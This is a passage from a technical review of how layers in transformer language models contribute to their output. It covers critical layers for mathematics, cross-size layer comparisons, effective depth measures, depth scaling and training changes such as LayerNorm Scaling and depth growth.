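Removing the persistent features does considerable damage, since a 0.90 rise in loss multiplies perplexity by about 2.5. The comparison with equally general features is convincing only in Pythia-410M, because the intervals for Pythia-160M overlap a good deal. Unexpectedly, removing the 19 persistent features that were hardest to interpret in Pythia-160M raised the loss by 0.91, while removing the other 32 raised it by 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to broken characters and fragments of text encoding. These features may persist because the tokenizer and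 the data keep producing the same fragments, in which case the features would be a product of the training recipe more than of the architecture.

Each persistent feature responded to much the same inputs from early in training, but the direction it writes in kept changing. Putting the directions from step 1,000 into the final Pythia-160M increased the loss by 0.96, about as much as removing the features. The features' influence may not have changed during training, though. As with separate seeds, the whole residual stream may have rotated, with later layers adjusting to read from the new directions.

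The last layer of Pythia-160M did change abruptly late in training. Between steps 80,000 and 120,000, its number of active features fell from 612 to 39, and its largest activations shrank to about a seventh of their size, while the model's loss kept falling smoothly. Training the autoencoder on ten times as much data didn't bring the missing features back. The last layer of Pythia-410M did not collapse this way. The successor role in Tigges and colleagues' study also moved to the last layer of Pythia-160M late in training, but it isn't clear whether the two changes are related. It is also unclear whether skipping the last layer would do more or less damage after the collapse, because Stecher and colleagues measured the layer's activations, not its effect on the model's output.

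### Critical layers for mathematics

The most direct evidence on fine-tuning comes from Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*. They skipped the layers of Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, by setting all of a layer's attention and MLP weights to zero. They tested four versions of each model:

- the base model, straight from pretraining
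- a version tuned to follow instructions
- a version trained on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1
- a version trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers that a program could check.

On 1,000 GSM8K problems and the 500 competition problems in MATH500, the same few layers stood out in nearly all the versions:

| | Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) | Llama-3.1-8B (32 layers) |
|---|---|---|
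| Critical layers for mathematics | 23 | 15 and 18 |
| Relative depth | 0.82 | 0.47 and 0.56 |
| Sublayers responsible | Attention and MLP | Both in layer 15, almost only the MLP in layer 18 |
| Early layers needed for coherent text | 1 | The first two |

Removing a critical layer lowered accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent from its normal level, in some cases to nearly that of random guessing. The drops occurred at the same layers for easy and hard problems. The models still wrote fluently. On a problem about how long it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages every 20 minutes, the base Qwen model without layer 23 correctly set up the division 120 / 0.4 but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300.

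On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no layer was critical in this way, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. Nepal and colleagues conclude that mathematical reasoning needs specialised layers and factual recall does not. But the larger drops in mathematics could arise without any specialisation, because errors accumulate over a solution with many steps. This makes the contrast with TriviaQA weaker evidence for specialised layers, though it doesn't explain why layer 23 matters more than its neighbours.

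### What fine-tuning can still change

The critical layers can stay in place while other parts of the profile change. *PragWorld* (2025) reports a small example from Phi-3.5-mini, tested on conversations with slight changes of wording. Before fine-tuning, switching off the MLP in any one of seven layers improved the model's accuracy. After fine-tuning, this effect was smaller for two kinds of wording change, and switching off the MLPs in the final layers lowered accuracy on those two kinds.

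*Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) looks at how early and late layers work together after fine-tuning. It covers five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The experiment combines the early layers of one model in a pair with the late layers of either model, and calculates

```
interaction = (gain from tuned late layers after tuned early layers)
            − (gain from tuned late layers after base early layers)
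```

This interaction has the same form as Kim and Lim's joint term for two layers. It would be zero if fine-tuning had improved the late layers independently of the early ones, but it was positive in all five pairs. The tuned late layers worked better when they received the output of their own model's early layers. In a separate experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two base models on the same prompts and target responses but changed how cues in the prompts related to the responses. Changing this relationship shifted the interaction in the same direction for all three seeds of both models. Fine-tuning data can therefore affect how a model divides computation across its layers.

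Heads can change roles during fine-tuning too. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how often models give in to a cue that favours a particular answer. In each of 15 checkpoints from five models, the researchers picked the head that attended most to the cue within a fixed band of layers. This head's attention to the cued answer had a correlation of 0.96 with how often the model gave in. When they chose the head once, in the base model, and kept it for the later checkpoints, the correlation was −0.47. Because they fixed the band in advance, the result can't show whether the role also moved to other depths.

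Nepal and colleagues' finding is compatible with all this, since it concerns which layers are indispensable for mathematics. It doesn't show that the whole influence profile is invariant.

### Path dependence

The base models already had their critical layers before any fine-tuning, so Nepal and colleagues are right that pretraining established them. The architecture may make those layers critical in any successful run. Or the outcome may be path-dependent, meaning that chance events early in the run determined which layers became critical, and later training built on that arrangement because it started from the existing weights.

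A small model shows how path dependence can survive fine-tuning. Suppose that two layers can make the same useful write, and that layer i contributes s(i)². Training adjusts both strengths until the contributions add up to a target of 1:

```
error               = 1 − s(1)² − s(2)²
loss                = ½ × error²
growth rate of s(i) = 2 × error × s(i)
```

Each strength grows in proportion to its current size, so the ratio between the two never changes. If the random starting values are 0.02 and 0.01, the first layer contributes four times as much as the second throughout training, and their contributions finish at 0.8 and 0.2. Removing the first layer then reduces the output by 80 per cent.

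If fine-tuning then raises the target to 1.5, both strengths grow by the same factor, and the contributions become 1.2 and 0.3. Removing the first layer still reduces the total by 80 per cent. Every fine-tuned version of this model would have the same critical layer, although the architecture treats the two layers identically. If the starting values were reversed, the second layer would be critical instead. Real training is far more complicated, but the example shows why agreement among versions of one base model can't rule out that the pattern is an accident of that model's pretraining.

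The difference between Qwen and Llama is more informative about the architecture. Both are pre-norm models trained to predict the next token, and their blocks have nearly the same design. But Llama's critical layers are close to the midpoint, while Qwen's critical layer is well into the second half. The midpoint is also where Csordás and colleagues found the division between the halves in Llama 3.1. If the difference between Qwen and Llama is real, critical depths are not the same in all transformers, or even in all pre-norm language models. These models could still share a coarser pattern, since both Qwen and Llama could no longer write coherent text when a very early layer was missing.

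The two models differ in width and number of layers, so architecture could still determine where the critical layers fall. Each design was pretrained only once, so the comparison can't separate the effect of architecture from differences in data or chance. A better test would pretrain several copies of one architecture from different seeds and fine-tune each copy in the same ways. If the architecture determines the critical layers, they should be the same in every copy. If they depend on the pretraining run, the fine-tuned versions of each copy should share that copy's critical layers but differ from versions of the other copies.

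## Does the pattern recur across model sizes?

Larger models usually have more layers, so comparing their influence profiles with those of smaller models requires deciding which layers correspond. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers and the 70B version has 80. Layer 16 of the smaller model could correspond to layer 16 of the larger one, which is the same distance from the input. It could also correspond to layer 40, which is at the same relative depth, or to layer 64, which is the same distance from the output.

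How to compare layers across model sizes depends on what a deeper model does with its extra layers. It may spread the same computation over more layers, so that each does less, or it may add stages that the smaller model lacks. Suppose a 28-layer model switches from building features to refining its prediction at layer 14. If a 48-layer model spreads out the same computation, it should switch at layer 24. If it adds stages instead, its first layers should resemble the smaller model's layer by layer, and some of its later layers should do things that no layer of the smaller model does.

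Researchers usually compare layers by relative depth, which stays the same if the pattern stretches in proportion to the number of layers. But some features may stay at a fixed distance from the output. A change that always came three layers before the end would be at a relative depth of 0.89 in a 28-layer model and 0.95 in a 64-layer one.

### Mapping a small model onto a large one

Csordás and colleagues tested the two hypotheses on a pair of Qwen 2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers and the other with 14 billion parameters and 48 layers. They trained a linear map from every layer of the small model to every layer of the large one, 1,344 maps in all. Each map predicts the large model's residual stream from the small model's, and its error is

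```
relative error = ‖h(large) − map(h(small))‖ / ‖h(large)‖
```

A perfect map scores 0, and a map that always predicts zero scores 1. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the 14B model is more likely a stretched version of the smaller one than a model that does entirely new computations.

The diagonal shows which layers match best, but not how well they match. Suppose a layer of the large model could be predicted with an error of 0.4 from the small model's layer at the same relative depth, and 0.5 from any other layer. It would lie on the diagonal even though much of its content had no linear counterpart in the small model. We should also expect some of this ordering, because both models start from the current token and end by predicting the next one. And the result comes from a single pair of models, as Csordás and colleagues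 acknowledge.

Wolfram and Schein (2025) made a broader comparison in *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 models from five developers, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. At each layer, they found the ten other texts whose vectors were closest to each text's own. Two layers are similar by this measure if texts have many of the same neighbours in both. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B had seven of the ten neighbours in common, compared with an average of about 0.05 if neighbours were chosen at random. Layers 10 and 30 of the same Llama model had none in common.

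A diagonal appeared for every pair of models, so the order of representations recurs well beyond Qwen. The match in relative depth is looser. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and Gemma-2-9B has 42, so the two layers in the example are at relative depths of 0.31 and 0.48. These layers may not be each other's best match, but Wolfram and Schein describe the shared progression as "stretched and squeezed" to fit each model.

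Other work on linear maps offers limited evidence on this question. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) describes maps from small models to large ones, but it pairs layers at similar relative depths from the start, so its results can't show that this pairing is the right one. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) reports maps between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B that had to produce usable answers through the other model's output matrix, and they succeeded only near the final layers. This test is demanding for middle layers, because a model doesn't normally convert their vectors straight into tokens, but the result shows that a map can have fairly low error and still be of little use to the other model.

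None of these comparisons measures a layer's causal effect.

### Three measures of effective depth

Hu, Zhou and Zhang, in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, came closer to comparing influence profiles. They applied Csordás and colleagues' method of skipping layers to Qwen 2.5 models of four sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. At every size, skipping a layer in the second half changed later layers and the output much less than skipping one in the first half.

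They also defined effective depth in three ways:

- **Cosine similarity:** the layer where the average similarity between the writes and the residual stream changes from negative (erasing features) to positive (strengthening them).
- **KL divergence:** the layer where the logit lens prediction's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum.
- **Top-5 overlap:** the layer where the overlap between the five likeliest tokens in the logit lens prediction and in the final one first exceeds 0.3.

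They divided each by the number of layers to get a ratio. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K:

| Model | Layers | Cosine similarity | KL divergence | Top-5 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the ratio stays about the same as models grow, so larger models have more layers that don't help build features. Across all 12 models and three tasks, the ratio was between 0.56 and 0.75 by cosine similarity, apart from one value of 0.43, and between 0.86 and 0.97 by top-5 overlap. By KL divergence it was between 0.75 and 0.95, apart from one value of 0.07.

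Each measure is fairly stable, but they disagree about where the transition is. In the 32B model in the table, cosine similarity puts it 14 layers earlier than top-5 overlap does. Both could be right, since a model could start strengthening features well before its leading candidates resemble the final ones. But a statement such as "the model uses 70 per cent of its depth" means little unless we know which measure it is based on. Even the earliest of the three estimates is usually later than the break near the middle of Llama 3.1 70B.

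The outliers show how fragile the thresholds are. The 0.43 comes from Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, and the same model scored 0.61 on the other two tasks. The 0.07 comes from a 1.5B model whose KL divergence fell below half its maximum at layer 1, counting from 0. A high value at layer 0 could cause this. For example, if the divergence were 20 at layer 0 and 9 from layer 1 through most of the stack, layer 1 would meet the criterion even though the prediction was still far from final. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, especially the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

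The four model sizes also provide limited evidence about depth. They cover only three depths, because the 1.5B and 7B models both have 28 layers, and all come from one family with a largely shared training recipe. The KL ratio rises from 0.82 to 0.93 between the 1.5B and 7B models, and the number of layers can't explain that rise. Hu and colleagues also used mathematics-trained variants as the base models at these two sizes, but general ones at the larger sizes.

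Hu and colleagues compared the base models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1. The reasoning versions write long solutions before answering, but they didn't use more of their layers. On GSM8K, cosine similarity gave a ratio of 0.65 for both 14B versions. For the 32B model, the ratio was 0.67 for the reasoning version and 0.73 for the base. Hu and colleagues attribute the better reasoning to longer text rather than deeper computation for each token. But the reasoning versions inherited their base models' weights, so some agreement between their ratios is expected.

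Harder tasks made little difference either. For the instruction-tuned 14B model, cosine similarity gave 0.58 on the commonsense test HellaSwag, 0.69 on GSM8K and 0.65 on AIME24, a set of difficult competition problems. But these tasks differ in much more than difficulty. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) describes a more controlled test, which varied the length of the reasoning chain within one task across five model families with 120 million to 14 billion parameters. Some of the larger models reached plausible predictions in fewer layers when the task was easier, and models used more layers to combine information across tokens when the chain was longer. The fixed ratio may therefore result partly from comparing averages over unrelated benchmarks.

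### Where MLPs help most

A study that removed MLPs before training suggests that the most useful part of the stack moves as models get deeper. Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025), in *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, trained pre-norm, Llama-style models from scratch. In each experimental model, they removed the MLPs from some layers and enlarged the remaining MLPs to keep the total parameter count the same. The layers that kept an MLP formed one block at the start, middle or end of the stack and made up 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of its layers.

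They expressed each design's performance as an average percentage improvement over a standard model. To score a layer, they took every design in which it had no MLP and divided the blame equally among all the layers without one:

```
score(layer) = average of (−improvement / number of layers without an MLP)
```

For example, performance fell by 2.04 per cent when only the last 20 of 40 layers kept their MLPs. Dividing that drop equally among the first 20 layers gives each layer 2.04 / 20 = 0.102 for that design.

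| Layers | Parameters | Stream width | Layers with above-average scores | Best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 285M | 1,280 | 3 to 10 | Last 90% (+4.72%) |
| 24 | 570M | 1,280 | 7 to 18 | Middle 70% (+1.81%) |
| 40 | 570M | 992 | 5 to 28 | First 90% (+3.41%) |

The above-average layers are in the middle of the two shallower models but closer to the input in the 40-layer one. Ikeda and colleagues conclude that in deeper models, MLPs may work better in earlier layers. They suggest that after many attention sublayers, the vectors may contain so much context that MLPs process them less well.

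The high scores in the middle are weak evidence that MLPs matter most there, because the scoring method itself tends to give middle layers higher scores. Suppose that performance in a 10-layer model depends only on how many layers keep an MLP, not which ones, and that it changes by −9 per cent with one, −3.5 with three, 0 with five, +1.5 with seven and +1 with nine. Layer 1 would then score 0 and layer 5 about 0.67. This happens because middle layers lose their MLPs only in designs that keep few of them, which do badly, while the first and last layers also lose theirs in designs that do well.

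This bias doesn't explain the shift towards the input, which shows up in the designs themselves. At 12 layers, keeping the MLPs in the last 90 per cent of layers worked best, while at 40 layers, three of the top five designs kept them at the start. But depth may not be the cause, since the 40-layer model was also narrower, and Ikeda and colleagues trained it at a third of the learning rate because some designs were unstable at the higher rate.

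Their larger models give little support to the shift. In a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion parameters, keeping the middle 70 per cent gave an improvement of 1.29 per cent, compared with 0.69 for the first 70 per cent and 0.52 for the last. When they trained such models on 104 billion tokens with a different learning-rate schedule, keeping the first 70 per cent lowered performance by 2.13 per cent, while keeping the last 70 per cent raised it by 0.62. Early placement was also the worst in the longer 12-layer runs.

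Even if the shift is real, it is compatible with a stable effective-depth ratio, because the two studies measured different things. Hu and colleagues measured where finished models of the usual design begin to refine their predictions, while Ikeda and colleagues measured where MLPs are most useful when the other layers can adapt to their absence during training. This difference also explains why the first layers have below-average scores in Ikeda and colleagues' results, although removing the first layer of a finished model is catastrophic. When the first layers are trained without MLPs, they still have attention, and the rest of the model never learns to rely on the missing MLPs.

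### Loss and the number of layers

Stretching a computation over more layers must bring some benefit, because deeper models tend to perform better. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, tried to measure that benefit. They assumed that width, depth and the amount of training data each contribute a separate part of a model's loss:

```
loss = A / width^a + B / depth^b + C / data^c + minimum loss
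```

They fitted this formula to 203 results from the models in Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 study of how loss depends on model size and data. The depth exponent b was 1.2 ± 0.3 (standard error), or 1.1 ± 0.2 when they excluded the first and last layers from the count. With an exponent of 1, doubling the number of layers halves the part of the loss due to limited depth.

The formula fits well overall, but its exponent is less certain. The deeper Chinchilla models were also wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. When Liu and colleagues refitted the formula to 200 random resamples of the data, the average exponent was 1.01 and varied by only 0.02. That spread is far smaller than the standard error of the main fit, and it is unclear which figure reflects the real uncertainty.

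Extra depth doesn't always lower the loss, either. *The Depth Delusion* (2026) reports that a 64-layer model with about 7 billion parameters had a loss 0.12 higher than a 32-layer model of the same size. This is consistent with the formula, because a deeper model with the same number of parameters has to be narrower, which increases the width term.

Liu and colleagues also measured the angle by which each layer turns the residual stream. In Pythia models of different depths, the first and last layers turn it by a large angle, close to 90 degrees in Pythia-410M. The layers in between turn it much less, and their angles shrink roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers in the model. This is strong evidence that middle layers take smaller steps in deeper models. The variance argument for untrained networks predicts less shrinkage. If the relative size of a write is 1/√l, doubling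 the number of layers reduces the average write by about 29 per cent, whereas the measured angles fall by about half. The rest of the shrinkage must come from training or from starting weights that are smaller in deeper models.

### Averaging over similar layers

Smaller steps could mean that the layers follow a smooth path, with more layers tracing it more accurately. Liu and colleagues argue instead that most middle layers behave like an ensemble. Each makes a rough attempt at the same overall change to the stream, and their errors partly cancel. With n layers and independent errors e of variance σ²,

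```
write(i)              = (target + e(i)) / n
sum of writes         = target + (e(1) + ... + e(n)) / n
average squared error = σ² / n
```

Near its minimum, the loss is proportional to the squared error, so it also falls as 1/n. Along a smooth path, each step has an error of about 1/n². If these errors are independent, they add up to about n^(−3/2), and the loss falls as 1/n³.

Liu and colleagues tested both cases with small residual networks that contained MLPs but no attention. Student networks with 6 to 48 layers learned to reproduce the output of a 128-layer teacher with random weights. When all the teacher's layers had the same weights, so that its residual stream followed a smooth path, the exponent approached 3 once training converged. When each layer had its own random weights, the exponent stayed near 1. The students in this second case also resembled language models in other ways.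 Their layers made small, even updates, and the updates from neighbouring layers pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

An exponent of 1 doesn't by itself identify an ensemble, because students of the smooth teachers also had exponents near 1 early in training. Liu and colleagues argue that early training is unlikely to explain the exponent in language models, whose training has gone further. Their design for more accurate steps separates the two cases better, since it raised the exponent to about 4 for smooth teachers but left it near 1 for the others. No published study appears to have tried this test on language models. The toy networks show that a residual stack can act as an ensemble when its task has no smooth solution, but they don't show that predicting text is such a task. Liu and colleagues accept that another mechanism could produce the same scaling.

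Kim and Lim found that training makes neighbouring layers in Pythia more dependent on each other. This is hard to reconcile with a simple ensemble, whose members shouldn't depend on each other. The layers might still make independent errors while relying on a shared stream, but nobody has shown this.

Liu and colleagues also allow for a less extreme version, in which layers form groups with different functions and a deeper model has more layers in each group. As evidence, they applied causal tracing to the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown". Of the six Pythia models they tried, only the 36-layer Pythia-12B gave a meaningful result, because the smaller models rarely predicted "Seattle". In that model, an early group of layers mattered at "Space Needle" and a later group mattered at "downtown". They compared this with published plots for three other models with 28 to 48 layers, and judged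 that the groups took up roughly the same share of each stack. This comparison is suggestive at best, since it relies on reading heatmaps from different experiments. The width of each group also isn't good evidence of an ensemble, because causal tracing restored the whole stream, which carries information from layer to layer even if only one layer wrote it.

Larger models also seem to respond more simply to small interventions. *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) reports that a small linear model can predict how sensitive GPT-2's output is to interventions at each depth, and that its predictions are better for the largest of three GPT-2 sizes than for the smallest. This would make sense if each layer in a larger model makes a smaller change, though an ensemble and a smooth path could both have that effect.

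### What scales with depth and what stays near the ends

The long middle of the profile changes most clearly with model size. In deeper models, the additional layers fall in this middle section, and each layer there makes a smaller change. Removing one of them should therefore do less damage, which fits Lad and colleagues' finding that models with more layers are more robust.

The first layer's special role stays confined to one layer as models get deeper. In Pythia models of every depth Liu and colleagues tested, the first layer makes an unusually large change to the residual stream. The last layer does too, but this is less universal, because in OPT models it doesn't turn the stream by a large angle on average.

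The point where the final prediction becomes readable also seems to stay near the output. In all 36 combinations of model and task that Hu and colleagues tested, top-5 overlap passed 0.3 with one to five layers remaining, whether the model had 28, 48 or 64 layers. The relative depth of this point looks stable because one to five layers is a small fraction of any of these models. A fixed distance from the output would also make the relative depth rise slightly in deeper models, and they did find a mild rise in the two logit lens measures.

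The position of the change in cosine similarity behaves more like a feature that scales in proportion to model depth, but the fit isn't exact. Apart from the one outlier, there were 7 to 11 layers above the change in the 28-layer models, 15 to 21 in the 48-layer models, and 17 to 21 in the 64-layer models. Scaling up proportionally from 48 layers would give 20 to 28 in the 64-layer models. Three depths are too few to distinguish a constant ratio from one that rises slowly in deeper models.

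Other features vary with size in ways that neither stretching nor a fixed distance explains. Qwen 3 32B begins to combine information from earlier tokens much later in its stack than the 8B and 14B models do, and Bali and colleagues found larger differences in head stability between layers in deeper models. A larger model can therefore keep the broad outline of a smaller one's profile but do important work at a different relative depth, even within one family.

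## What happens when only the architecture or only the training is changed?

The most direct way to find out whether architecture or training produces an influence profile is to change one and keep the other fixed. Changing only the training can make late layers matter more in a network with the same final architecture. Changing only the architecture can also move influence, but not always in the intended direction. Most of these experiments used small models, usually with one training run per condition. Some comparisons that look controlled also change several things at once.

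### Scaling down the normalised input

*Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* compares several versions of one pre-norm language model. One version changes only the architecture, others change only the training procedure, and some change both. The models have either 360 million parameters and 32 layers or 1.7 billion parameters and 24 layers. At each size, all versions had the same data, number of training steps and optimiser settings.

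The architectural change is LayerNorm Scaling, which Sun and colleagues proposed as a remedy for the curse of depth. It divides the normalised input to each sublayer by the square root of the layer's index:

```
ordinary pre-norm     write(l) = layer(Norm(h(l)))
LayerNorm Scaling     write(l) = layer(Norm(h(l)) / √l)
```

The aim is to stop the residual stream from growing so large that late layers can hardly change it. Before training, the stream's variance grows in proportion to depth under ordinary pre-norm. If layers respond linearly to their inputs, LayerNorm Scaling reduces the variance of layer l's write from about 1 to 1/l. The stream then grows much more slowly:

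```
Var(h(l)) = 1 + (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/(l − 1))
```

| Layer l | Stream variance, ordinary | Stream variance, scaled | Relative size of write, ordinary | Relative size of write, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.8 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 16 | 4.3 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| 64 | 64 | 5.7 | 0.125 | 0.05 |

LayerNorm Scaling keeps the residual stream small, but it shrinks the late layers' writes even more, so before training these layers change the stream less than they would without the scaling. Any benefit to them has to come during training, when the stream's variance in ordinary pre-norm models rises far above its starting level and the scaling could limit that rise.

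In these models, the scaling moved influence towards the input rather than making late layers more influential. At both sizes, the depth score was lower than in the baseline. The provisional predictions also came to resemble the final ones earlier in the stack, and skipping late layers disturbed later computation less. The loss on held-out text hardly changed, going from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one. An architectural change therefore moved the profile with little effect on how well the models predicted text.

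The paper suggests that model size may explain the conflict with Sun and colleagues, who didn't test the method on larger models. Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the 360-million-parameter model already showed the shift. The calculation for untrained models suggests that training may not have enlarged the late layers' weights enough to make up for their smaller inputs, but the paper doesn't test this.

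### Growing a model during training

The training change was to start with a shallow model and add layers during training. In a method called MIDAS, the model begins with four layers. After each stage, the researchers copy a block of four layers from the middle of the stack, insert the copy directly after the original and continue training. The two blocks start with identical weights and optimiser state, then diverge.

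The 24-layer model went through six stages, each longer than the one before:

```
steps in stage i = 170,000 × i / (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6)
```

The first stage lasted about 8,000 steps and the sixth about 49,000, and training then continued at full depth for another 30,000. The model had all 24 layers for only about 40 per cent of its training, which reduced the computation to about 77 per cent of the baseline's. The finished network had the same architecture as the baseline.

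The researchers also introduced a variant, LIDAS, which copies the four layers around the exact middle of the stack. In an eight-layer model, for example, MIDAS copies layers 1 to 4 and LIDAS copies layers 3 to 6.

Both methods made the 1.7-billion-parameter model depend more on its late layers. The researchers measured this partly with the tuned lens, which works like the logit lens but first passes the residual stream through a small trained map for each layer. On a task that required looking up a variable's value, the baseline's provisional predictions reached their final accuracy by layer 18, while those of the grown models kept getting more accurate up to the last layer. The grown models also had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE and lost more accuracy when the researchers skipped late layers.

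These differences don't arise because the grown models learned less. Their loss on held-out text was 1.97 with MIDAS and 1.96 with LIDAS, compared with 1.96 for the baseline. They did better on maths word problems, scoring 16.1 per cent with MIDAS and 18.6 per cent with LIDAS, compared with 13.8 per cent for the baseline.

Growth also changed the roles of individual layers. In the middle of the grown models, the attention sublayer's write was smallest relative to the stream in the first layer of each four-layer block and largest in the last. In the MIDAS model, skipping the second layer of a middle block disrupted later tokens more than skipping any other layer except the model's earliest ones. The third layer of each block drew directly on the writes of almost all the layers before it.

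The grown models also tolerated swaps of whole blocks better than the baseline did. Reversing four neighbouring layers did much more damage than swapping blocks, especially when the four layers spanned two blocks. The order of layers within a block evidently mattered more than the order of the blocks.

This is strong evidence that training influences the layers' roles, because nothing in a 24-layer pre-norm stack distinguishes every fourth layer from its neighbours. When the blocks were three layers long in the larger model and eight in the smaller one, the peaks moved to the ends of those blocks. A chance difference between training runs would be very unlikely to follow the block boundaries each time.

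The evidence for greater use of late layers is somewhat weaker. At 360 million parameters, both grown models had higher depth scores than the baseline on MATH, but only MIDAS did on MQuAKE. The researchers retrained the smaller models with a second seed and confirmed the main test results, but they don't report depth measurements for those runs.

Still, the grown models contradict the strong version of the architectural view, at least for the middle and late layers.

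### Combining growth with LayerNorm Scaling

The researchers also grew models that used LayerNorm Scaling, and growth again increased the use of late layers. Its effect on the profile therefore doesn't depend on ordinary pre-norm scaling. The effect on test scores is less consistent, as these results for the 1.7-billion-parameter models show:

| | Word problems, ordinary training | Word problems, LIDAS | Simple reasoning tasks, ordinary training | Simple reasoning tasks, LIDAS |
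|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pre-norm | 13.75 | 18.59 | 34.84 | 47.34 |
| LayerNorm Scaling | 11.00 | 17.32 | 44.38 | 43.32 |

On word problems, growth raised scores by 4.8 points without the scaling and by 6.3 with it. On the simple reasoning tasks, growth raised scores by 12.5 points without the scaling but lowered them by 1.1 with it. This looks like an interaction between architecture and training, but each result comes from a single run, and in the smaller models, changing the seed alone moved the MIDAS score on the reasoning tasks by 5.9 points.

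The table also shows that a model can do better without using its late layers more. LayerNorm Scaling alone raised the score on the reasoning tasks by 9.5 points, even though it shifted computation towards the input.

### Depth, sparsity and the position of normalisation

*When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* tests both architectural and training changes. The researchers first trained pre-norm models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping the width and most training settings fixed and choosing the best learning rate for each depth. They then replaced one layer at a time with the linear map that best approximated it, and counted the layer as effective if replacing it raised the loss by more than 10 per cent.

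By this test, the number of effective layers rose from 12 to 18 as the total rose from 12 to 32. The paper somewhat inconsistently also gives the 12-layer model a score of 0.75, which would mean that only 9 of its layers were effective. With either figure, the extra 20 layers added fewer than 10 effective ones. Adding layers, a purely architectural change, therefore lowered the share of layers that did something a linear map could not.

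The paper's causal score is harder to interpret. It is the average effect of skipping a layer on each later layer, divided by the square root of the number of layers. Even if the average effect were the same in the 12-layer and 32-layer models, the score would be 39 per cent lower for the 32-layer models.

The researchers then varied four factors that they describe as forms of sparsity. The training factors were the strength of weight decay and the length of the training sequences. The architectural factors were grouped-query attention, in which several attention heads share keys and values, and mixture-of-experts, in which each token passes through only some of the model's MLPs. According to the paper, more sparsity of any of these kinds tended to go with lower variance in the stream and more effective layers.

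The result for weight decay is surprising because Csordás and colleagues expected weight decay to limit the influence of late layers. The sparsity paper argues that it also slows the growth of the residual stream, which should make late layers more influential. Both effects are possible, and the experiments suggest that the second can be stronger. Because the paper's scores are averages over the whole stack, they don't show which layers gained influence.

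Moving the normalisation step may change the profile more than any of these adjustments. Sun and colleagues compared two small models with the same training recipe and found that post-norm made the early layers the dispensable ones. Other researchers have proposed new residual connections to control the variance of the residual stream. Better test scores from such designs would not show that the profile had changed, just as the scores for LayerNorm Scaling did not.

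### Sharing layers and ignoring the question

Language models are trained to predict every token in their training text, including unpredictable ones. In a maths exercise, for example, the numbers in the question are nearly arbitrary, while the answer follows from them. Csordás and colleagues suspected that late layers might mostly estimate the probabilities of unpredictable tokens, leaving less capacity for working out the answer.

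To test this, they trained models from scratch on arithmetic problems from the DeepMind Mathematics dataset. In one version, the training loss covered both the question and the answer. In the other, it covered only the answer, so the model still read the question but did not have to predict it. The architecture and the problems were the same in both versions.

They also compared a standard transformer with MoEUT, a mixture-of-experts universal transformer. A universal transformer applies the same weights at several depths, so a method it learns in an early layer is also available later. Both models had 244 million parameters. The comparison can't isolate the effect of sharing weights, because MoEUT also uses mixtures of experts, which the sparsity paper associates with more effective layers.

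In residual erasure tests, the standard transformer trained to predict the question made little use of the second half of its layers, much like large language models. When trained without the loss on the question, it used significantly more of its layers for the answer. MoEUT used more layers than the standard transformer even when trained to predict the question, and removing the question from the loss seemed to increase this further.

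Either change was therefore enough to deepen the computation. However, the evidence comes from manual inspection of only four problems. Every model answered one of them incorrectly, so using more layers doesn't mean the calculation was correct.

Csordás and colleagues also report accuracy on multiplication and division problems longer than those in training:

| | Loss on question and answer | Loss on answer only |
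|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 41% | 48% |
| MoEUT | 36% | 63% |

Masking the question, so that the models did not have to predict it, improved accuracy by 7 points in the standard transformer and 27 in MoEUT. Which architecture did better also depended on the objective, as MoEUT was 5 points behind without masking and 15 points ahead with it. This is the same kind of interaction as in the earlier two-by-two example, but in accuracy rather than in the influence profile. Repeated runs might give different margins.

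Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on the same arithmetic data for 10,000 steps. The late layers seemed to have become more important, but closer inspection showed that the change mostly affected the last one or two tokens before the answer. Masking the question, so that the loss applied only to answers, had no apparent effect.

The objective may therefore matter most while the model is first forming its layers' roles. This would fit Nepal and colleagues' finding that critical layers persist after fine-tuning. But the fine-tuned model was also more than ten times as large and was pretrained on far more than arithmetic, so the timing of the change is not the only possible reason.

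### Block design and objective in fine-tuning

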